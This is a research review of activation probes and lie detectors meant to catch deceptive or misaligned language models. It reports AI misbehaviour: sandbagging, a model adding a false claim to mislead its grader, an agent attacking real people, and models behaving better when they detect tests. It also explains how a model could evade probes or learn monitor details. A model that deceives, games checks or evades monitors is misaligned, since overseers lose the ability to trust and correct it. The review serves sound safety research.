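How much this matters depends on what the developer wants from the monitor. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors can be one useful auditing tool among many, from a "strong hope", that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. A detector can fulfil the weak hope even if it responds to misbehaviour in general and not to lying in particular. To test it, researchers only need to show that a model organism does something harmful and that the detector helps to catch it. Testing the strong hope requires proof of what the model believes.

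One reason to look for harmful actions rather than harmful goals is that developers ultimately want to prevent harm. Another is that a model could have a bad goal without being aware of it, so even an honest answer would not reveal it. But the most dangerous plans may require a model to know its goal across many separate conversations. Evidence of a harmful goal would also suggest that the model will try again, whereas a single harmful action could be a mistake that won't recur.

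For the strong hope, Cooney and colleagues sketch a structured argument, a format that engineers use to lay out which evidence and assumptions a safety claim rests on. It ends in a claim such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal to self-exfiltrate", meaning to copy itself out of its developer's control. In outline, it works like this:

1. A red team builds model organisms and collects conversations in which some of them lie. For each lie, it shows that the organism believes the opposite of what it says.
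2. A blue team tries to pick out the lies while keeping false alarms acceptably rare. The share that it fails to flag is the measured miss rate.
3. The developer argues that the game was no easier for the blue team than real use would be. This requires that models behave the same way when someone is evaluating the detector, and that the red team put at least as much pressure on the detector as the training of a frontier model would.
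4. If so, the measured miss rate can stand in for the miss rate on the new model. The developer runs the detector on that model and uses Bayes' rule, with a starting estimate, to work out how much a clean result should lower the probability that it has the goal.

Cooney and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make this argument with high confidence, and they identify three main gaps. One is the difficulty of proving what the model organism believes. To be sure of its labels, a red team may have to use only beliefs that the organism shows openly in several harmless settings, and lies about those beliefs are probably easier to detect. A belief that one method can expose may also be easier for other methods to detect, and no one has measured how much easier.

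A model may also behave differently when researchers evaluate the detector. If it recognises the evaluation, it could tell lies that are easy to detect there and save subtler ones for deployment. The measured miss rate would then be lower than the miss rate in deployment. Cooney and colleagues know of no direct study of this in lie detection, although some models already behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers see some reason for optimism, because a red team can check whether a lie got past the detector and can therefore train a model to evade it as well as it can.

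The remaining problem is that the red team has far less computing power, data and freedom to train models than a frontier developer. Frontier training could therefore produce lies that are harder to detect than any the red team created. Letting the red team train its model organisms directly against the detector would help, but it is unclear how far this can make up for the difference in scale.

All three gaps tend to make the measured miss rate too low. But counting a model's reflexive responses as lies can make it too high, so a developer needs to know what the test cases were before adding a safety margin to the published rate.

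### A blinded game with sandbagging models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports a game of roughly this kind, run by AISI with the research organisation FAR.AI. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. It created the sandbaggers by password locking, which means training a model to underperform unless its input contains a particular password. The red team could prove that these models still had the ability by supplying the password.

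The blue team didn't know how many models were sandbagging. It had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then 80 more in which it could also fine-tune them. To win, it had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each innocent model at most 50%, and provide understandable evidence for every accusation.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
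|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent copy of a small Llama model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The scoring rules probably encouraged the team to exaggerate its probabilities, but it also wrote that only Cedar should be deployed.

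Across the game and the follow-up work, the researchers tried ten methods, three of which relied only on what the models wrote. Reading transcripts didn't expose Cedar, which had learned to imitate a weaker model's mistakes. Changing the prompt to see whether performance jumped was misleading, because models that weren't sandbagging improved too. Getting the models to write the user's side of the conversation also failed to distinguish the sandbagging models from the others.

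Three methods used training. Fine-tuning on a single correct example from a test restored both sandbaggers' performance on that test. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, and the researchers confirmed that result only afterwards. The same training sometimes improved innocent models too. Fine-tuning on a different test restored Cedar's performance but not Oak's, because Oak sandbagged too selectively. Training the models not to refuse requests had no useful effect.

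The other four methods worked on the models' internals. The blue team used deception probes during the game, and the researchers tried the rest once they knew the answers. Probes trained on sandbagging were about as useful as the deception probes. Adding random noise to a model's weights sometimes improved its performance, but this also happened when the model wasn't sandbagging. With sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more interpretable features, the researchers found suspicious features in both sandbaggers. But they also found a feature for refusing unethical requests in the ordinary Llama model, which could have led to a false accusation.

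The deception probes, which followed the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many of the tests. The blue team would have made somewhat better predictions if it had relied on them. It didn't, because it struggled to confirm that the probes had found the right pattern and because they also raised false alarms, for example on Baobab's double negatives. Maple's scores looked high only because the blue team had compared them with a small sample of ordinary chat, and the effect disappeared when the researchers later used a larger, more varied sample.

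Oak's probe scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password. The blue team had warning of this because it had instructed each model to sandbag and checked whether the probe's score rose. Oak's score didn't rise, so the team disregarded the probe instead of treating its result as a sign of innocence. A developer can run the same check on a new model without knowing whether it is misaligned, but a probe that detects sandbagging on instruction may still miss sandbagging that a model has learned.

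The probes therefore caught one of the two sandbaggers, and two models are far too few to give a miss rate. Taylor and Bloom, in *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, warn against inferring detection rates from the game, even when the five simpler models from a practice round are counted. They also think the sandbaggers probably don't see themselves as sandbagging. Oak's training may have taught it to underperform automatically, in which case the probe had no deception to find. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a short summary of the project, notes that a genuinely deceptive model would probably have to reason about when and how to underperform, which might make it easier to catch. But the rules made the probes' task easier by barring the red team from training its models against any detector that reads activations.

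### Easy cases and missing cases

Medical researchers face similar problems when they evaluate a diagnostic test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes how two of them distort error rates. One is spectrum bias, which arises when the people in a study differ from those who will take the test in practice. If researchers recruit severely ill patients and healthy volunteers, the test will miss fewer cases and raise fewer false alarms than it would in a clinic, where many patients have mild disease or another illness with similar symptoms.

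Many probe evaluations take their deceptive cases from models that were clearly instructed to lie and their honest cases from everyday chat. Leaving out ambiguous responses, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did, further narrows the range of cases tested. The choice of cases also matters for monitors that read text. The AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one such monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful test attacks, depending on how the researchers had generated them.

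Verification bias arises when a test's result affects who gets a definite diagnosis. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Doctors confirm the disease with a more invasive procedure, which they are more likely to order after an abnormal scan. Patients whose disease the scan missed often never have the procedure, so they aren't counted as misses. In one study the scan appeared to miss 2% of cases, but a statistical correction raised the estimated miss rate to 35% and cut the false-positive rate from 87% to 33%. A clear scan had seemed to divide the odds of disease by 6.5, but after the correction it divided them by only about 1.9.

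A deployed activation monitor would be prone to the same error if investigators mainly checked the cases it flagged. They would rarely discover the lies it missed, so it would appear to miss very few. Laboratory tests have a milder version of this problem. Cooney and colleagues discarded any lie that wasn't revealed in the model's written reasoning, and probes may miss those lies most often.

### What imperfect tests are still good for

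The tests can still be useful even if their miss rates are inaccurate. Cooney and colleagues use their instructed lies mainly to compare detectors and find their weaknesses. A test that is too easy for every monitor may still rank them correctly.

Experience with COVID-19 antibody tests gives this reply some support. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues, 2021) compared several tests on blood samples from a random sample of residents in a German district. It then repeated the analysis without the borderline samples, to imitate the clear-cut ones that manufacturers had used early in the pandemic. Roche's two tests missed the fewest cases in both analyses, so the clear-cut samples did identify the best products. They were less reliable for choosing between those two, because the test that missed fewer cases in the clear-cut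 samples missed more in the full set. Its miss rate rose from zero to about 6%, while the other's rose from 0.5% to about 3%.

Tests can also show that a monitor detects the wrong thing. One researcher trained a probe to detect whether a model believed it was being monitored. The probe separated monitored from unmonitored conversations perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. When the researcher deleted a single tag from the prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.50, whereas deleting a random piece of text of the same length made little difference. The researcher concluded that the probe had been responding to the prompt rather than to the model's belief.

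That experiment is inconclusive because the model also relied on the tag to know whether anyone was watching. Without the tag, a probe that really read the belief would have failed too. But the probe failed a second check as well, because when the researcher removed its direction from the model's activations, the behaviour that was supposed to depend on the belief continued. A direction associated with refusing harmful requests, which had an AUROC of 0.97 compared with 0.59 for simple statistics about the text, passed the same kind of check. Removing it cut the refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed the rate by only about two percentage points.

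The Llama deception probe also did better than simple text statistics on data unlike its training set, but its creators did not publish a test of whether its direction affects the model's behaviour. A monitor doesn't strictly need to pass such a test. Smith and colleagues note that a by-product of deception could be enough to detect it, just as an interrogator can use signs of stress that play no part in the lie. Relying on a by-product is riskier, though, because another model might deceive without producing it.

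A poor result on an easy test is also informative if the labels are right. The best probe on trained organisms missed most of their denials, so it would be surprising if it did better on a model that kept its goal out of its written reasoning. We can infer less about such a model from a good result. Smith and colleagues argue that no one can currently check whether detectors work on strategic deception, though they don't predict that detectors will fail. They think a developer would need evidence that a detector works before taking a costly step, such as pausing a deployment, when the model has done nothing visibly wrong.

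## Does the model know that it is being monitored?

A misaligned model has no reason to disguise its activations unless it suspects that someone reads them. Researchers have mostly measured whether models think they are being tested, rather than whether they suspect that their activations are being read.

People often confuse three beliefs that a model can hold. The first, called evaluation awareness, is that it is being tested and not in real use. The second is that a person or a program checks what it writes and does, and the third is that a detector reads its activations. Monitoring awareness covers the second and third beliefs, and a model can have it without evaluation awareness. For example, an agent that handles refunds may be sure that its customers are real and that another model reviews its messages. A model can also hold the second belief without the third, as when a model taking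 a maths benchmark knows that a program will mark its answer but doesn't suppose that anyone records its activations.

The difference matters for the miss rate. If a misaligned model expects people to check only its text, the baseline miss rate still applies.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a training transcript in which Claude Mythos Preview seems to have believed that its output would be graded. The model had instructions not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a line declaring that it hadn't. When the researchers translated the model's activations into sentences, the translations described the line as a way to mislead whatever was grading the task, although the model had written nothing like this itself. A model that tries to fool a grader in this way is thinking about who will read its output, but it need not have any view about who reads its activations.

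### What models say about being tested

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions unprompted that it might be in a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) gave rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Some models searched for the files that would grade them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies how this kind of reasoning arises, because it could help a model evade its developer's oversight.

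In June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), which covers the same research by the laboratory Neo Research, says the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

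Counting how often a model says it is being tested usually underestimates how often it notices, because a model can notice a test and not mention it. The count can also change for reasons unrelated to what the model believes. Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings. The count also depends on how researchers treat retries. Some automated auditors rewind a conversation when the model says it is in a test, then try a different message. If the model doesn't mention a test the second time, researchers have to decide whether to count it as aware in that conversation.

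Researchers can also ask the model, but Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that the question itself suggests a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model asked afterwards can reread the conversation and connect clues that it hadn't connected at the time. A model can also deny its awareness to hide it.

Answers to direct questions can also differ from the beliefs a model acts on. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would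 harm real people.

### What probes can decode

Researchers can read the model's activations instead of relying on what it reports. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues trained linear probes to tell test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used for their deception probe. For the main probe, Nguyen and colleagues asked the model whether it was being evaluated and supplied either "yes" or "no" as the answer. They averaged the activations at each answer and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction.

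The probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on a separate set of test and deployment prompts, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters, and 0.517 for a random direction. A probe trained only on the difference between "yes" and "no", without the question about testing, scored 0.682, so part of the main probe's score may come from something more general than evaluation awareness. The researchers also chose the best of the model's 80 layers using these same prompts, so the 0.816 is probably a little too high.

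They then ran the probe on scenarios that researchers use to test for deception. It classified all of the insider-trading prompts, 94% of the sandbagging prompts and 81% of the role-plays as test-like, but only 37% of the prompts from another set of lies. Some of the baseline miss rates for deception probes come from scenarios like these. If the probe is right, those rates were measured on a model that had registered the situation as artificial.

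The probe may have been responding partly to style. Prompts it classified as tests often had more formatting, and those it classified as deployment tended to be slightly shorter. When real users asked maths questions that resembled a benchmark, the probe's score moved towards "test". Neither length nor special characters alone could explain the result, but a probe can combine many such cues. It could therefore classify a prompt as a test even if the model had not concluded that it was being tested.

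This signal did not grow steadily with model size in a 2026 comparison of 11 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families. Larger models in a family sometimes gave a weaker signal. In both Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, probes read the distinction best at late layers in the smaller models and at early layers in the larger ones. A researcher who kept reading a late layer could therefore mistake this shift for a drop in awareness. The probes also gave consistently stronger signals than the models' behaviour did.

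### Translating activations into sentences

A probe can only detect a property that someone has chosen in advance. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on Opus 4.6, a natural language autoencoder, has no such list of properties. It consists of two language models trained together:

1. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives the activations for one token, in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a short description of them.
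2. The reconstructor, a copy of the same model cut off at the layer under study, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original activations.
3. Training rewards both models for making the reconstruction as close to the original as possible. If h is the original list of numbers and ĥ the reconstruction, it reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between them.

The idea is that if the reconstructor can recover the activations from a description, the description must contain much of their information. The researchers measure the recovery by the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Their tools reached 0.6–0.8.

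This training goal doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The researchers kept them readable by first training the verbaliser to write summaries of text, and by penalising it for drifting too far. The descriptions still contain false details. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the passage never mentioned. The general theme is more often right than the details, especially when it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

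To look for unspoken awareness, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model read the descriptions for those tokens. If any description referred to a test, they counted the transcript as showing awareness. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97%.

The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic for signs that the model suspected a test, according to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers treated this 4% as roughly the background rate. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test. It was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

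No one can observe the model's true belief directly, so the researchers checked these figures by changing things that should affect it. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, such as by turning a formal chemistry question into a message from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it. Together with the gap between tests and real use, these results are good evidence that the method detects something related to the model's belief.

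The method's figures don't give the probability that the model holds the belief. In a scenario that tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the method found less awareness than the model had expressed. The model's remarks about testing took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss them. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the remarks often didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions.

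### Recent frontier models

The latest figures are higher, but they measure different things. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research counted how often OpenAI's models mentioned that they might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic had an AI investigator examine its models' internals and scored how far awareness of a test had influenced a choice. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses those scores. AISI's figure comes from a test of a pre-release model, described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026).

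| Model | What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, an intermediate version | Mentioned an alignment evaluation | 43% | Forkast |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mentioned an alignment evaluation | 16% | Forkast |
| Claude Opus 5 | Awareness of a test shaped a choice | 32% | cheema |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Awareness of a test shaped a choice | 35% | cheema |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Awareness of a test shaped a choice | 36% | cheema |
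| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Awareness of a test shaped a choice | 43% | cheema |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% | AISI |

The two figures for Mythos 5.2 are compatible, because the scenarios differed and because a model can consider that it might be in a test, dismiss the idea and carry on as before, which would count towards the 96% but not the 43%. As cheema complains, Anthropic doesn't report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour or whether the behaviour got better or worse, so the 43% doesn't show how far the test results would differ from real use.

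The fall from 43% to 16% in OpenAI's models is no more conclusive. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of being tested, or might only show its awareness less. The news site AIAIAI.FYI reports in *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) that OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Anthropic acknowledges in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because the written reasoning may not show when a model knows it is being tested.

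All these figures measure how often a model thinks it is being tested, not how often it thinks it is being monitored. A model that takes under 1% of ordinary conversations to be tests could still believe that its developer is monitoring all of them.

### How models behave when they think someone is watching

Researchers can test whether awareness matters by telling a model that someone is measuring its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports such a test in a coding environment built to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

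The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated in almost none of peralice's other specially built environments, while still exploiting a flaw in an ordinary coding task. We would expect this if the model had become better at recognising temptations set by researchers, and not just more honest.

In a larger OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks, in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often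 guessed the purpose wrongly.

The two results may differ because the line peralice added told the model that the benchmark measured its behaviour, which comes close to stating the objective. A model may need to know what the evaluators are looking for before it can adjust its behaviour. But the models and tasks also differed, so Fable 5.2 might simply respond more strongly than OpenAI's models do.

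Researchers have also changed a model's awareness more directly. Hobbhahn's talk describes an experiment in which a model's covert misbehaviour increased when Apollo removed remarks about being tested from its written reasoning, and decreased when Apollo inserted such remarks from another transcript. While auditing Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed one direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. This led to moderately more misaligned behaviour, according to a passage from the company's report that Ivanov quotes. Suppressing random directions had much less effect, so damage from the intervention doesn't easily explain the change.

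Believing that a situation is a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Mythos 5 apparently took its targets to be simulated and attacked them. A model has a reason to behave well if it expects a grader to penalise misconduct, but it may be more willing to do harm if it thinks nobody can get hurt. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that AISI has found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

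None of these experiments told a model that a detector was reading its activations. But evaluation awareness can defeat an activation monitor even if the model doesn't disguise its activations. Suppose a misaligned agent recognises an audit and does its task honestly. A probe for sabotage correctly finds none, and the auditor passes a model that will commit sabotage after release. A monitor that keeps running in deployment could still catch the model if it misbehaves there and doesn't disguise its activations.

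### Why a model cannot feel a probe

A model cannot detect a probe reading its activations. At each layer, the model computes a list of activations h and passes it to the next layer. The probe computes its score, w · h + b, from a copy of h, so the next layer receives the same h as it would without the probe, and every later step is unchanged. Any basis for suspecting a probe must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps from the training data, the prompt, or an action that someone blocked because of a flag.

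A few monitors do more than read the model's activations. The Did-You-Lie probe, for example, adds a question to the conversation asking the model whether it lied. The model can see the question and may infer something from it, but by then it has already written the response being checked.

Unlike reading activations, steering changes the model's computation. Researchers multiply a vector v by a strength c and add it to a layer's activations h, so the next layer receives h + cv. Adding random noise also changes what the next layer receives. The model could in principle detect either change. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that models can sometimes notice and correctly name a concept that researchers have added to their activations.

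Training can make models much more reliable at detecting concepts added to their activations. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to report whether someone had added a concept, such as "London". On 121 concepts that hadn't appeared in training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the additions and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases, with no false alarms. Before the training, the seven models detected between 0% and 8% of additions.

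The ability was narrow. Gemma 2 9B, another of the models, usually detected vectors that pointed in a similar direction to those in its training, but mostly failed to detect others. It correctly ignored random noise of the same strength as the vectors 94% of the time. The training also lowered its score on a school maths benchmark from 82.8% to 13.0%. A weaker version of the training kept most of the detection and lowered the score less.

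Detecting the steering didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tried to steer five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the training made all five more likely to give those answers. So a model that detects a change to its activations may still be unable to undo it.

Steering can expose behaviour that a model would otherwise hide by suppressing its awareness of being tested. But a model that has learned to detect steering might infer from the intervention that it is in a test. A probe that only reads activations does not carry this risk, which gives auditors a reason to keep steering separate from ordinary monitoring.

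### From awareness to a probability

To estimate the evasion probability q, a developer needs the probability that a misaligned model suspects its activations are being read. The developer can't simply substitute published rates of evaluation awareness for that probability, but can work out how much they help in estimating it.

Start with the errors in the measurement. Let t be the true share of transcripts in which the model thinks it is in a test. Suppose a method flags a share d of the aware transcripts and a share f of the unaware ones. The share that it flags overall is

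r = td + (1 − t)f,

and therefore

t = (r − f) / (d − f).

The method flagged 26% of Opus 4.6's transcripts on SWE-bench Verified as showing awareness of being evaluated. It also flagged two of 50 real coding transcripts, which suggests a false positive rate of about 4%. At that rate, the model was aware in about 23% of the SWE-bench transcripts if the method detects every aware transcript, and in about 48% if it detects only half of them. Nobody knows what share it detects, and with only two flags to go on, the false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. Both flags came from conversations about evaluations, which shows that a decoder can flag a transcript because of its topic, even when the model doesn't believe it is being evaluated.

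False alarms are probably less of a problem with spoken awareness. If f is close to zero, t is about r/d. Because d can't exceed 1, the share of transcripts that mention a test is roughly a minimum for t. For GPT-5.6 Sol that minimum would be 16%, but the true share could be far higher.

The next step is from tests to activation monitoring. Let m be the probability that the model suspects that someone is reading its activations, m₁ the same probability when it thinks it is in a test, and m₀ when it doesn't. Then

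m = tm₁ + (1 − t)m₀.

Suppose t is 96%, taking AISI's figure for Mythos 5.2 at face value. If the model never connects tests with activation monitors, m₁ is zero and m is at most 4%. If it always does, m₁ is one and m is at least 96%. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth from t alone, because t doesn't measure m₁. In ordinary deployment, where t may be below 1%, m depends almost entirely on m₀, which rates of evaluation awareness don't measure either.

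All of these rates also come from models not known to be misaligned. A model with a hidden goal has more reason to think about whether it is being monitored, so its awareness could be higher. It also has more reason to hide that awareness, so it could reveal a smaller share of it in its text. Decoding would avoid this second problem only if the decoder works equally well on such a model.

The model also doesn't have to be sure that it is being monitored. If disguising its activations has little downside and getting caught would end its plans, even a small suspicion could be enough to make it try. q therefore depends on how often a misaligned model thinks monitoring is likely enough to act on, which could be much more often than it thinks monitoring is probable. A developer who wants a safe upper bound on the miss rate should set this probability to 1 for a frontier model that may have learned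 about probes from its training data, unless they have direct evidence of what the model believes about its activations.

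## What does the model know about the monitor?

A model that suspects someone is reading its activations can't do much about it without knowing something about the detector. A misaligned model could have any of several levels of knowledge, and each higher level would in principle let it do more.

| What the model knows | What it could do with the knowledge |
|---|---|
| That activation monitors exist | Behave well whenever one might be running, or change its activations without knowing whether that helps |
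| Which property this monitor scores | Choose misconduct of another kind, such as harm that involves no lie |
| How the monitor is built | Judge which cases the design is likely to miss |
| How it scored the model's own past behaviour | Repeat whatever got low scores, without understanding why |

The most useful thing a model can know about a linear probe is its list of weights, w. If the model changes its activations by δ, the score changes by w · δ, which for a given size of δ is largest when δ points along w. A random change of the same size typically moves the score only 1/√d as much, where d is the number of activations the probe reads, and is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. In Llama-3.3-70B, d is 8,192, so a random change typically has about a ninetieth of the largest possible effect. But a model that knows the probe scores deception doesn't have to guess at random, because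 its own representation of deception may overlap with w.

### What a model can read

The obvious way for a model to learn about monitors is through text. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Loss of Oversight* that developers have started to use linear probes in some products, and a model trained on recent web pages could learn this. Research papers give more detail, including a probe's training data, layer and threshold, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also released their code.

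A model's pretraining data can't contain the weights of a probe built for that model, because developers fit those weights to its activations after training it. Knowing the published method for building the probe wouldn't let the model work out the weights either, unless it could run experiments on its own activations. An agent with access to its developer's files is a bigger risk, because it might find the monitor's settings or a log of past flags. Some of the models in Hobbhahn's talk searched for the files used to grade them.

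Developers could try to remove information about monitors from the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes how O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological hazards before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models didn't acquire the knowledge, and it was difficult to restore by fine-tuning. Filtering out text about monitors would probably work less well. A model that understands neural networks could infer that its developer can read its activations, and an agent with web access could look up what was filtered out. Filtering might still hide the details of a particular monitor's design.

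### What training can teach without words

Feedback from a monitor can change a model's behaviour even if the model has never read anything about monitors. If flagged responses earn less reward in training, the model shifts towards responses that don't raise flags, which may be honest or may be lies that the monitor misses. A model that learns to tell such lies this way isn't evading deliberately, so the evasion probability q doesn't cover it. Instead, the monitor's baseline miss rate for that model is higher than the one researchers measured before the training.

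Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied which of the two a model learns. Their dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The experiment had three steps:

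1. They trained a logistic-regression lie detector on 5% of the examples, using activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.
2. They ran the detector on the remaining examples and simulated raters who like lies unless the detector exposes them. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. With these values, the raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time.
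3. They trained the model on the raters' preferences with one of two methods. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and a second model that has learned the raters' preferences scores them. In DPO, the model learns only from the existing pairs of answers.

Before any of this training, Llama lied in 22% of its answers. The table shows three of the trained models.

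| Training method | Lies the detector missed during labelling | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5% | 8% |
| GRPO | 43% | 93% |
| DPO | 18% | 15% |

With GRPO, the model switched abruptly from honesty to evasion once the detector missed more than about 25–30% of lies. Above that rate, over 85% of its answers were deceptive, and almost all of those got past the detector. With DPO, the model lied less than 25% of the time at realistic miss rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO lets a model try many answers and find out which ones score well, whereas DPO gives it one fixed pair of answers per question, from which it is hard to learn what makes a lie undetectable.

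An accurate detector helps because it leaves the model few successful lies to learn from. When Cundy and Gleave gave the scoring model more exact information about the rewards, the detector had to be more accurate before GRPO produced an honest model. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model also reduced lying. When the detector missed about a third of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. The penalty made much less difference when the detector missed about 9% of lies.

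Current detectors could easily be too weak for this kind of training. The best probe on trained model organisms missed a median of 60% of their lies, although the task and threshold were different.

In the experiment, the detector always read the activations of the original Llama as it processed an answer, rather than those of the model in training. The trained model could therefore evade the detector only by wording its lies differently, and the detector relied partly on wording. This means the experiment doesn't show that models can disguise their activations. Many of the successful lies scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms.

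A developer could create this kind of feedback without meaning to. Cundy and Gleave point out that showing raters a warning light when a probe detects deception amounts to the same procedure. Other developers may do it on purpose. Goodfire's *intentional design* describes a plan to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of data. Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, expected that frontier developers would not adopt such methods soon because the engineering would be too much trouble. A commenter replied that the engineering would take a few days at most.

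### Updating the probe during training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a September 2026 experiment that targeted activations more directly, by training a model so that its activations would score lower on a probe. When the probe was kept fixed, the activations moved to the side of the boundary that the probe classified as safe, but the model kept helping with harmful requests. The probe penalty fell to zero, while the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

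When the probe was kept up to date as the model changed, the model's behaviour improved too. Qwen3-14B's honesty on the MASK benchmark rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe design. New probes trained on the finished models still separated honest from dishonest answers with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99, about the same as before.

This result is better than Nanda feared. He thought that regularly retraining the probe during training might produce a model that no probe could read, whereas if the probe stayed fixed, a new one would probably still work afterward. But the Qwen model got no reward for lying, unlike the models Cundy and Gleave trained, so training put less pressure on it to evade the probe. The researchers also tested the new probes on the same kind of examples they had trained them on, and leave open what stronger training pressure would do.

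### Why a held-out monitor is better evidence

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) compares two uses of the same test. Suppose 90% of the models a developer might train are misaligned, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

If the developer discards each model that fails and tries an unrelated idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, because aligned models that pass (0.1 × 0.9) and misaligned models that pass (0.9 × 0.1) each make up 9% of all models. If the developer instead trains the model to pass, and a small change is enough to get a misaligned model through, then nearly every model passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%.

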